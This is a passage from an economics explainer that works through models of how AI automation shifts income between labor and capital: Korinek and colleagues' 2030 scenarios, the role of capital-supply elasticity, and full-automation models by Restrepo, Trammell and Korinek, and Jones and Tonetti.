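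The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, although some are based on data. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application look like automation, as do about three quarters of the requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. The modest scenario's ratio of new to automated tasks matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987–2017. The extreme scenario sets this ratio to zero, which has no precedent in those estimates.

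In all three scenarios, the labor share starts at 60 percent, σ_T is 0.5, and the capital-supply elasticity is 3, so a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but their survey of 10,980 American adults suggests that public opinion is closest to the substantial scenario. They asked respondents what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. In the model, the answers imply a median labor share of 57.2 percent in 2030. Respondents did not forecast the labor share themselves, so this figure depends on the model as much as on their views.

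### The three terms of the labor-share equation

For small changes, the model's labor share follows an equation with three terms. Write T for the part of all work that AI does or helps with, U for the automated part of that use, N for the number of new tasks per automated task, and G for the productivity gain in logarithms. Then

change in labor share ≈ −(1 − N)UT + (1 − σ_T)UTG − (1 − σ_T) × (capital share / labor share) × change in rental price

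All changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small.

The first term is displacement, less whatever new tasks give back. In the substantial scenario, T is 0.12, U is 0.75 and N is 0.25:

−(1 − 0.25) × 0.75 × 0.12 = −0.0675

The second term is the gain to labor from cheaper machines. The automated tasks now cost less than the tasks that people keep, and because tasks are complements, spending shifts toward the human ones. With G at 0.45:

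(1 − 0.5) × 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.45 = +0.020

The third term is the effect of scarcer capital. Firms need more of it to run AI, which raises its rental price by about 4.6 percent, or 0.045 in logarithms. Tasks done by capital become more expensive, and their part of total spending grows:

−(1 − 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 = −0.015

The total is −0.0675 + 0.020 − 0.015 = −0.062. The labor share falls by about 6 percent, from 60 to about 56 percent.

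The same calculation for all three scenarios, using the published inputs and returns to capital, gives:

| Term | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, less new tasks | −0.010 | −0.0675 | −0.270 |
| Cheaper automated tasks | +0.003 | +0.020 | +0.108 |
| Scarcer capital | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.048 |
| Total | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.210 |
| Labor share from this equation | 59.4% | 56.4% | 48.6% |
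| Labor share from the full model | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Displacement is by far the largest term in every scenario. The equation is accurate for the first two scenarios but understates the fall in the extreme one by more than three points, so forecasters who expect very large changes should use the full solution.

Augmentation has no separate term. If people in the substantial scenario used AI only as an assistant, but just as much and with the same gains, the first two terms would be zero. The rental price of capital would rise by about 1.4 percent, and the labor share would be 59.7 percent instead of 56.1 percent.

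Measured productivity would rise by about 3 percent in either case, so a productivity forecast such as Acemoglu's or Penn Wharton's cannot by itself show how the gain will be split between labor and capital. The split depends on how much AI use automates tasks, which is hard to observe. For example, a programmer who has AI write a whole function and then checks the code has automated one task but still does another.

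### The size of the fixed-share error

A forecaster who assumed fixed income shares and knew each scenario's GDP would predict that labor income rises by the same percentage as GDP. The table compares that prediction with the results from Korinek and colleagues. All percentage increases are relative to the economy's path without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
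| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labor income, fixed-share forecast | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor income, model | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, model | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, a forecaster who assumes a fixed labor share predicts that AI will raise workers' total earnings by 32 percent. In the model, it raises them by 0.5 percent, and almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that presents the model to the public, puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. A fixed labor share of 60 percent implies labor income of $26.6 trillion, which is about $6.5 trillion too high.

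Labor income stays almost flat even though the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. That average covers only people with jobs, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent without AI. About 8 percent fewer people are working, which cancels nearly all of the gain in pay. A forecaster who estimated total labor income from the wage alone would overestimate it.

The effect on pay also differs by occupation. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and pay in other occupations is 33.6 percent higher. Total pay in cognitive occupations, counting the unemployed as earning nothing, falls by 31 percent. A forecaster who predicted the labor share correctly would still be wrong about both groups if they assumed the same raise for each.

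The error is much smaller in the other scenarios. A fixed share overstates labor income by about 7 percent in the substantial scenario and by about 1 percent in the modest one. Someone projecting total wages for 2030 could reasonably accept the smaller error, because ordinary uncertainty about growth over those years is greater.

In the modest scenario, workers receive only about 22 percent of the extra output from AI, compared with the 60 percent that a fixed share would give them. In the substantial scenario, they receive about 10 percent. A fixed share is therefore a very poor guide to who gains from AI, even though it can forecast total labor income well because AI adds so little to that total.

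### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is robotics. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI takes over no physical tasks. The supply of workers outside cognitive work therefore limits production, and their wages rise steeply in the extreme scenario. Capable robots would compete with these workers and would probably push the labor share below 45 percent. The scenarios stop at the start of 2030 mainly because they leave out robotics, and readers have no basis for extending them. By then, GDP in the extreme scenario is growing by 15 percent a year, a rate the model was not designed to project over decades.

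The model also omits improvements to machines for tasks that were already automated before 2024, although it includes better machines for newly automated tasks. In Jones and Liu's account of the twentieth century, improvements in already automated tasks kept the labor share stable. Leaving them out makes the projected fall somewhat too large, but probably not by much over four years.

For contracts, medical notes and similar work, the model treats each performance of a task as a separate input, with the same elasticity of 0.5 between any two. A contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer are therefore complements, just like legal work and construction. Most clients would presumably see them as close substitutes and move toward the cheaper one, but the model prevents this by fixing in advance how often people use AI. If customers could switch freely, spending on human work would be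 lower than the second term of the equation implies.

The model also assumes perfect competition. If a few AI developers could charge well above their costs, some of the gain that the model assigns to wages would become profit. The model treats all capital as one good, so a data center and a warehouse earn the same return. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, government responses, and the fall in spending that might follow mass layoffs.

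Anthropic publishes objections from the economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress. The model includes the rise in the return to capital, the third term of the equation, partly because several reviewers pointed out its importance.

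These choices affect the size of the result more than its direction. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that income shifts from workers to investors in every scenario. This happens because the inputs to each scenario have AI automating more tasks than it creates for people. If there were one new task for every automated task, the first term would be zero and the cheaper machines would push the labor share up. In the substantial scenario, changing only that input would leave the share slightly above 60 percent. A forecaster who expects new tasks to keep pace with automation, as they did from 1947 to 1987, could therefore use the same model to defend a nearly constant share.

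## How the supply of capital divides the gain between wages and profits

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios all use a capital-supply elasticity (ε) of 3, a value Korinek and colleagues chose by judgment. If ε is 1 instead, the average wage falls in two of the scenarios rather than rising.

### The factor-price frontier

Under competition and constant returns to scale, everything an economy produces goes either to workers or to the owners of capital:

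Y = wL + RK

R is the rental price of capital, which covers depreciation and the owner's net return. When technology improves, output grows by the productivity gain plus whatever additional labor and capital contribute. Total income grows by the same amount, partly because the wage and the rental price change and partly because there is more labor and capital to pay. The contributions of additional labor and capital appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

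labor share × % change in wage + capital share × % change in rental price = % productivity gain

The combinations of wage and rental price that a technology allows form the factor-price frontier. Better technology moves the frontier outward, and the supply of capital determines where on it the economy ends up. With a labor share of 60 percent and a productivity gain of 3 percent, the possibilities include:

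| Change in rental price | Change in wage |
|---|---|
| none | +5% |
| +4.5% | +2% |
| +7.5% | none |
| +12% | −3% |

Each 1 percent increase in the rental price of capital lowers the average wage by two thirds of a percent. To a first approximation, this holds regardless of which tasks AI automates or what the task elasticity is. Displacement affects the average wage only by increasing demand for capital, which raises its rental price.

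### When capital is unlimited

If investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the first row of the table applies and workers receive the whole productivity gain. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved this result. For an economy with a single good, their argument starts from what is left for workers after firms have paid for capital:

wL = F(K, L, θ) − (r + δ)K

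Here θ is the state of technology, r the interest rate and δ the rate of depreciation. Better technology raises output, F. Firms may also install more capital, but the last machine they add just covers its own cost, so it leaves workers' total pay unchanged. If r is constant, the whole gain from better technology goes to workers' pay.

In an economy with many goods, Caselli and Manning's result also requires that investment goods not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most price data satisfy this condition. The result applies to the average wage, so some groups can still lose, although at least one kind of worker must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain.

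The proof fails if new technology lets firms raise their markups, or if production comes to depend on a scarce input other than labor. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth needed to make robots, where the owners of the rare earth could collect the gain. They also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so the proof doesn't rule out a long period of lower wages during the adjustment.

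The constant interest rate is the assumption that AI is most likely to make false. In Korinek and colleagues' model, capital is worth about three and a half years of output, so each percentage point added to its return costs workers about 3.5 percent of output, or almost 6 percent of their pay.

### The scenarios with scarcer or more plentiful capital

Korinek and colleagues reran two of their scenarios, changing only ε. GDP, the average wage and the capital stock are relative to the economy's path without AI, where the net return is 6.5 percent.

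| Scenario in 2030 | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock | Net return | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, ε = 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +9.3% | 7.6% | 55.1% |
| Substantial, ε = 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +13.8% | 7.0% | 56.1% |
| Substantial, ε = 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +15.7% | 6.8% | 56.5% |
| Substantial, unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +18.2% | 6.5% | 57.0% |
| Extreme, ε = 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | +33.5% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
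| Extreme, ε = 3 | +32.4% | +9.7% | +56.3% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| Extreme, ε = 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | +67.1% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Extreme, unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | +82.2% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

The same AI, used just as widely, lowers the average wage by 9 percent or raises it by 30 percent, depending on the supply of capital. In the worst case, wages end up below their mid-2026 level.

The labor share falls in every row, even where workers receive the whole productivity gain. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario with unlimited capital, GDP is 143, of which workers receive 70 and owners 73. The owners' income rises because they hold 82 percent more capital and each unit earns what it did before. With ε at 1, workers receive only 50 and owners 71. Owners receive almost the same total in both cases, but they invest much less when capital is scarce.

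The reruns probably exaggerate the effect of scarcity, because they hold the amount of automation fixed. If computing power were expensive, firms would presumably use less of it and leave more of the work to people.

### The threshold for falling wages

For small changes, Korinek and colleagues derive the value of ε at which the average wage stays where it would have been without AI. In the notation of the labor-share equation, U is the automated part of AI use, N the number of new tasks per automated task, and G the productivity gain in logarithms:

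threshold ≈ [capital share − σ_T + U × ((1 − N)/G − (1 − σ_T))] / labor share

The amount of work that AI does is missing from the formula. To a first approximation, wider use makes the change in the wage larger but doesn't alter its direction. The direction depends mainly on (1 − N)/G, which compares the work people lose with the saving on each task. For the substantial scenario,

[0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5)] / 0.6 = 1.3

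The formula puts the threshold elasticity at 0.8 in the modest scenario and 1.0 in the extreme one. The extreme figure is unreliable, since wages in the full model are 9 percent lower at an elasticity of 1. Interpolating between the reruns at 1 and 3 gives a threshold of roughly 1.5 in the substantial scenario and 1.7 in the extreme one. Both are below the assumed value of 3, but not by a wide margin.

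If AI only helps people with their tasks, U is zero and the threshold is negative, so the average wage rises no matter how scarce capital is. Automation with small savings, which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as "so-so," has the highest threshold. The next table uses the extreme scenario's assumptions that 90 percent of AI use is automation and no new tasks appear.

| Productivity gain on each task | Threshold for ε |
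|---|---|
| 11% | 14 |
| 22% | 6.6 |
| 35% | 4.1 |
| 57% | 2.4 |
| 123% | 1.0 |

With ε at 3, AI would lower the average wage if it raised productivity by 35 percent on the tasks it takes over, but not if it raised productivity on them by 57 percent. When the cost savings are small, the productivity gain does little to offset the higher price of capital.

Korinek and colleagues describe a harsher variant of the substantial scenario, with 90 percent automation, no new tasks, slower re-employment and an ε of 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Workers therefore earn about 7 percent less in total, whereas a fixed-share forecast would have them earning 7 percent more. Keeping the income of cognitive occupations at its old level would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

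So-so automation lowers wages under a wide range of conditions, but it can't lower them very far. A firm will give a task back to a person once the rental price has risen, relative to the wage, by more than the saving on that task. Together with the frontier, this condition implies that the average wage cannot fall by more than about the capital share times G. For a technology with an 11 percent gain, the limit is 4 percent.

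### Saving and the return on wealth

In the simplest growth models, a single family that never dies does all the saving. If the return on capital rises above the rate at which the family discounts the future, the family saves more until the return falls back to that rate. The long-run supply of capital is therefore unlimited at that return, as Caselli and Manning assume.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, changed one feature of this model. Each year, some households lose their wealth, for instance because a business fails or because the owner dies and leaves nothing to the next generation. Other households have to keep building new fortunes, and they will do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. In the long run, without economic growth,

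return = discount rate + *p* × *c* × capital's share of income after depreciation

where *p* is the fraction of households that lose their wealth each year and *c* measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption. Moll and colleagues set *p* at 4.5 percent and *c* at 2, so a rise of 10 points in capital's share adds 0.9 percentage points to the return. Automation raises that share and therefore raises the return permanently.

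They illustrate this with American automation between 1980 and 2014, assuming that it caused the entire rise in the gross capital share, from 34.5 to 43 percent. Automation cuts the cost of each automated task by 30 percent, which makes the economy 2.5 percent more productive. The return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, which uses up roughly the whole productivity gain. Output grows by 11 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower by 2020 and still 1 percent lower in the long run. With unlimited capital, the same automation would have raised the average wage.

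Evidence on returns fits this account only loosely. The interest rate on safe assets fell by about three percentage points between 1960 and 2020, which suggests that capital became more abundant. But Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant figure is the return on everything investors own, including businesses, and estimate that it rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980. They calculate the return on business capital by dividing its income by the cost of replacing it, so profits from market power also raise the measured return. They acknowledge that higher markups would affect returns in the same way as automation, so we can't tell from the rise which of the two caused it.

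### How large the elasticity is likely to be

Moll and colleagues assume that raising the return by one percentage point eventually increases the supply of capital by about 50 percent, or an ε of about 6. They call this conservative because much of the evidence suggests a less elastic supply. Korinek and colleagues use half that value, partly because of this evidence and partly because households take decades to adjust their wealth fully.

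Household saving alone might justify an even lower ε. Microeconomic Insights' *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* reports a study of Denmark's wealth tax that found a long-run elasticity of wealth with respect to the after-tax return of about 0.7. At Korinek and colleagues' rates of return, a 1 percent rise in the rental price raises the net return by 1.8 percent, so the Danish estimate corresponds very roughly to an ε of 1.2, below the thresholds of 1.5 and 1.7. If American households had to finance all the capital that AI requires, wages could fall in both scenarios.

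Which households save also matters. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In the main version of their model, automation raises growth and inequality, and real wages fall in the short run.

Foreign investors can make the supply of capital much more elastic. A small country can borrow almost unlimited capital at the world interest rate. The United States is so large that its borrowing raises that rate, and the rate will also rise if AI increases the demand for capital everywhere at once.

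Foreign capital also widens the gap between GDP and national income. Suppose foreigners finance all the additional capital in the extreme scenario with unlimited supply. GDP rises from 100 to 143. Of the 43 additional points, about 14 replace worn-out equipment and 19 go to the foreign owners. Residents gain the remaining 10, all of it in pay. A forecaster who applied today's labor share to the full increase would estimate that workers gain 26.

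Building time limits the supply of capital over a few years. Korinek and colleagues chose a higher ε than five years of ordinary saving would support because much of the capital that automates cognitive work is computing equipment, which companies finance in a world market and build in a year or two. This argument is good for chips and data centers but weaker for the electricity they need. A data center earns nothing without power, so if power plants and transmission lines take longer to build, they limit how quickly the whole investment can proceed.

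ε therefore rises with the length of the forecast. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If AI spreads within two years and the capital takes ten to arrive, the average wage can fall first and recover later.

Very rapid growth could raise the return to capital even if the supply of capital were otherwise elastic. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so they need a higher return to put off consumption. With the value of *c* that Moll and colleagues use, each additional percentage point of permanent growth adds two points to the long-run return. Workers would lose about 7 percent of output at first, although their wages would then grow faster. Korinek and colleagues leave out this link between growth and returns, and say that including it could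 raise the return to capital substantially. Their wage figures for the extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15 percent a year, are therefore probably too optimistic.

### Rising wages with a falling labor share

Six of the eight reruns combine a higher average wage with a lower labor share. In January 2026, Autor and Kausik proposed a general rule for when this happens. They proved that, in a competitive economy, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages. They estimated that the share was above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that the decline in the US labor share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

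These estimates hold capital per worker and measured productivity constant while the labor share changes, although automation normally changes all three. A machine that takes over a task saves money and increases the demand for capital, which brings in more capital or raises its price. The formula behind the estimates leaves out the size of the saving and how investors respond, which together determine whether wages rise or fall in the reruns.

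Cantore and Levine (2012) explain why the estimates also depend on the unit of capital. The weights in a CES production function look like income shares but change with the units of the inputs, so economists cannot estimate them without specifying those units. A standard solution is to measure every input relative to a reference point. If today's capital per hour of work is set to 1, its logarithm is zero, and Autor and Kausik's formula implies that a 1 percent fall in the labor share lowers the wage by 1 percent. The same result follows from the fact that the wage equals the labor share times output per worker, with output held constant.

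Their qualitative claim is right, since a lower labor share can coincide with higher pay, as in Yango's model, and often does. But a forecaster should not rely on the size of their estimates.

### From a correct labor share to a forecast of pay

In the substantial scenario, the labor share in 2030 is between 55.1 and 57.0 percent for every ε of 1 or more. Over the same range of ε, the effect on the average wage runs from a 1.6 percent loss to a 5.6 percent gain. A forecaster could therefore predict the labor share to within a percentage point without knowing whether AI had raised or lowered the average wage.

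Adding an output forecast to a labor share forecast helps only if both make the same assumption about capital. Suppose a forecaster takes the labor share of 41.2 percent from the extreme scenario with ε at 1, and combines it with GDP growth from a model with unlimited capital, which puts output 43 percent higher. Total labor income would then appear to fall by 2 percent. With the GDP figure from the same scenario and the same ε, it falls by 17 percent.

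Unemployment also keeps total labor income from rising as much as the average wage. In the extreme scenario with unlimited capital, the average wage rises by 30 percent but labor income by only 17 percent.

The average can also hide large differences between workers. In a fuller version of Moll and colleagues' model, automation leaves the average wage roughly unchanged, but real wages fall by 10 percent for workers at the 25th percentile of pay and rise by 7 percent for those at the 95th.

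## What happens to shares when machines can do all the work

In the scenarios for 2030, people still have many tasks that no machine can do. Under full automation, machines can do every task that production needs, and in most models the labor share then falls toward zero. How fast it falls depends on how quickly machines can build more machines, and whether it reaches zero depends on what else stays scarce.

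### Machines and people as perfect substitutes

Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case:

Y = AK + BL

Each unit of capital produces A a year, each worker produces B, and neither needs the other. Under competition both earn what they produce, so with K units of capital and L workers, the labor share is BL/(AK + BL). In the table, workers start with 60 percent of an output of 100, and effective capital, AK, grows by 30 percent a year.

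| Year | Output | Labor income | Labor share | Output growth over the next year | Labor income if the share stayed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 12% | 60 |
| 5 | 209 | 60 | 29% | 21% | 125 |
| 10 | 611 | 60 | 10% | 27% | 367 |
| 20 | 7,662 | 60 | 0.8% | 30% | 4,597 |

A forecaster who predicted output correctly but kept the labor share fixed would overstate labor income sixfold after ten years and 77-fold after twenty. The wage does not fall, though, because it equals B, which does not depend on the number of machines.

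If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, the same twenty years of capital growth would cut the labor share to 10 percent and raise wages sixfold. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as residents leave wages unchanged once investors have equipped everyone, while immigrants with different skills raise residents' total pay.

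Wages can fall if robots draw equipment away from people. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one that combines workers and equipment in a Cobb-Douglas function. When robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector until both sectors earn the same return, which leaves workers with less equipment. If the exponent on equipment is 0.4 and robots improve by 6 percent a year, wages rise only if the technology that workers use improves by more than 4 percent a year.

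### Why growth speeds up at the same time

Output growth in the table rises from 12 to 30 percent a year, even though capital grows at a steady rate. With a constant workforce, output growth equals the capital share times the growth rate of capital, so output grows faster as the capital share rises.

Capital can keep growing at 30 percent because each new machine earns as much as the last, even without extra workers. If owners reinvest a fraction *s* of what capital earns and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

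growth of capital = *s*A − δ

indefinitely, even if workers save nothing. With half of the earnings reinvested and 5 percent depreciation, growth of 30 percent requires A to be 0.7, so that a machine produces 70 percent of its own cost every year.

That is about six times the present figure. In the Anthropic Institute's model, where capital is worth three and a half times annual output and earns 40 percent of that output, A would be about 0.11. With that value, capital would grow by only 0.7 percent a year, and the labor share would still be 57 percent after twenty years. Perfect substitution therefore leads to a rapid collapse in the labor share only if machines also reproduce themselves much faster than today's capital does.

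In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point where the savings of people who own machines and AI cover the cost of maintaining and extending automation. Before that point, automation relies partly on workers' savings, so it can undermine its own funding if it cuts their pay too quickly. Automation also shifts income toward owners, which can bring breakaway closer even if the latest round of automation lowers output.

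Breakaway does not determine what happens to labor income. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total pay can remain substantial even near full automation if AI makes people productive enough in the tasks they still do. It can also shrink because fewer jobs are left, even as average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

Growth becomes faster than exponential if A rises. Trammell and Korinek argue that firms have a strong incentive to improve machines once labor no longer limits production. Suppose A starts at 0.7 and rises by 5 percent a year. The growth rate of capital then climbs from 30 percent in the first year to 49 percent in the tenth and 83 percent in the twentieth. After ten years the labor share is about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent if A stays constant.

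Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions, people's reluctance to save when they expect to be richer cannot prevent faster-than-exponential growth. As the return on saving rises, people have more reason to postpone consumption. The saving rate could fall fast enough to prevent such growth only if people became steadily less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

### Restrepo's model of work and compute

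*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives an equation similar to Y = AK + BL from much weaker assumptions, which helps answer the objection that Y = AK + BL assumes its conclusion. The paper allows almost any production function with constant returns to scale and makes two assumptions about technology. First, artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. Robots do the physical work, so "compute" includes the energy they need. Second, the supply of compute grows without limit.

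Within each kind of work, people and compute add up:

work done = human labor + compute used / compute needed to replace one worker

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, possible examples of which are energy production, logistics and scientific research, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

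In the long run, compute takes over every kind of bottleneck work. Comparative advantage, the theory that two trading partners usually gain by specializing, does not reserve any of it for people, because the number of people is limited and compute keeps growing. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, so moving some compute into it would raise output. People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them.

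If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace everyone's work, and A is output per unit of compute. An economy that began as Cobb-Douglas, with people and machines multiplying each other's output, ends up adding them together. Supplementary work contributes a further term that does not grow with compute.

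When machines can do all the work, wages depend on the cost of replacing a worker. If the compute that could do an electrician's work rents for $30 an hour, the electrician earns $30 an hour, because hiring a person saves the firm that much. People with several skills specialize in whichever task takes the most compute to replicate. People who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate it. Wages stay positive but no longer rise with output.

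The labor share cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of machines, so it tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers at the low end of that range, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Matching eight billion brains would take another 10 to 20 doublings, or 8 to 16 years at that pace. The labor share could then be at most 50 percent. This assumes that software becomes as efficient as a brain, that robots can do the physical work, and that chip production keeps growing as fast as it has.

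In Restrepo's model, wages change smoothly during the transition if compute is scarce, because firms automate gradually. If compute is plentiful and the algorithms arrive one by one, firms adopt each one immediately, and wages can jump up or down. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay drops at once to the cost of replacing them.

When AI also does research, output grows faster than compute. If research becomes harder at the rate implied by one set of economy-wide estimates, compute growth of 30 percent a year would produce output growth of 40 percent. Growth does not explode in this version because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given rather than letting higher output finance more compute.

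### Objections from Restrepo's discussants

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether compute can replace every kind of work. They argue that spectators pay to see an athlete's human struggle as well as speed. Restrepo replies to such cases that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. That is plausible for diagnosing an illness but much less plausible for running a marathon.

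Thompson and colleagues don't think this objection rules out growth. If the tasks AI can do are enough for output to grow indefinitely, the economy can expand without automating the rest. The labor share then depends on demand. It still goes to zero if people spend a shrinking fraction of their income on human performances, but not if that fraction stays constant.

Their second objection is to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns. Because the production function describes consumers' tastes as well as technology, this assumption implies that people who become ten times richer buy ten times as much of everything at unchanged prices. In reality, richer people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment. If they also prefer human providers, this shift could support the labor share, a possibility Restrepo's model rules out. Constant returns also leave out scarce inputs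 such as rare earth minerals, which could limit growth even with unlimited compute.

Thompson and colleagues are also less confident that workers gain. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and earn their old wages there. But today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so an economy without AI is the wrong baseline for their pay. The proof also fails if the zone would have to compete with AI firms for land or energy, as Restrepo acknowledges.

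Finally, they object to treating the growth of compute as given. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and they expect the specialized chips used for AI to meet similar physical limits. If chips stopped improving, doubling capacity would require doubling spending. Trammell and Korinek put spending on all information-processing equipment at just under 2 percent of American GDP. If that spending doubled every ten months, it would equal all of GDP in about five years. The estimate of 8 to 16 years therefore depends on large gains in the efficiency of chips or software. Without them, full automation could be technically possible for decades before it became profitable.

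### The approach to full automation

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the labor share can collapse before machines can do everything. Tasks are ranked by complexity, and machines take over ever more complex ones. Some scenarios have no upper limit on complexity, and people may always have enough work for wages to keep rising. Others have a limit, and machines can do every task within a few years or decades.

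Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version of the production function:

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ_T − 1)/σ_T

Here *b* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Capital (K) is spread over those tasks and labor (L) over the rest. The formula holds when there is more capital per task that machines can do than labor per remaining task, or K/b > L/(1 − b). Otherwise people also work on tasks that machines can do, and output is K + L.

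The table assumes a task elasticity of 0.5 and 20 machines per worker, each as productive as one person on any task it can do.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | 95% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 56% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 95.2% or more | 21.0 | 5% | 1.0 |

Automation first raises the wage, because people concentrate on the few scarce tasks that everything else depends on. As fewer of those tasks remain, too many people compete for them and the wage falls. Once 95.2 percent of tasks are automated, a worker adds no more to output than one machine, and automating the remaining tasks has no further effect. With 200 machines per worker, the labor share at 90 percent automation would still be 71 percent and the wage would be about 51. The speed of automation relative to investment therefore matters as much as the share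 of tasks automated.

Korinek and Suh fitted their model to economic data and found that wages rise, then fall and stay low. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but not the final level. Data from an economy that still needs people cannot show how much a worker would be worth next to a machine that does the same job, because different values fit the past equally well.

New tasks for people can only delay this outcome. They have offset much of past automation, and Trammell and Korinek warn that counting only today's tasks makes full automation look closer than it is. But people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do any new human task as soon as it appeared.

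In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), the supply of compute depends on investment. Developers who invest more in chips and research can automate a larger fraction of tasks. A CES production function combines these tasks, which are complements. Within each task that AI can do, the work of people and the work of AI systems running on chips add up, as in Restrepo's model. GATE answers one objection from Restrepo's discussants, because high output pays for more compute, which raises output further. Once AI can do every task, people compete with a stock of AI workers that investors can keep enlarging.

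### Weak links and the delay of decades

Korinek and Suh's model and GATE both allow explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti cite both, but argue that any explosion would take decades to build up. They start from weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however abundant the others become. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite.

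Their evidence includes the share of American business income that goes to information technology, which has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. Computer prices fell faster than firms found uses for computers, as one would expect if computers complement other inputs. This is good evidence about machines that people operate, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace their operators.

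In the model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions. In the first, machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate in American private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve by 9.5 points a year, the rate in the computer industry.

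Each version has three possible long-run outcomes, which depend on the tasks hardest to automate.

| Hardest tasks | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 100% | explosive |
| People always do a small fraction of all tasks | 0% | slows to about 0.5% a year |
| The human fraction shrinks forever without reaching zero | about 38% | stays high or explodes |

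In the second row, machines do their tasks so cheaply that firms spend almost nothing on those tasks, and nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining ones. This is the opposite of the usual prediction about AI. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, the labor share tends to 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building as tasks that may need people for decades.

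The simulation results have changed between drafts. The January figures come from Jones and Tonetti's third draft and the March figures from the fourth. The May figures come from Jones's slides for a talk at Stanford, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

| Simulated result | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as in the past: income in 2040 compared with steady growth | +4% | +3% | +4% |
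| The same, in 2060 | +19% | +13% | +15% |
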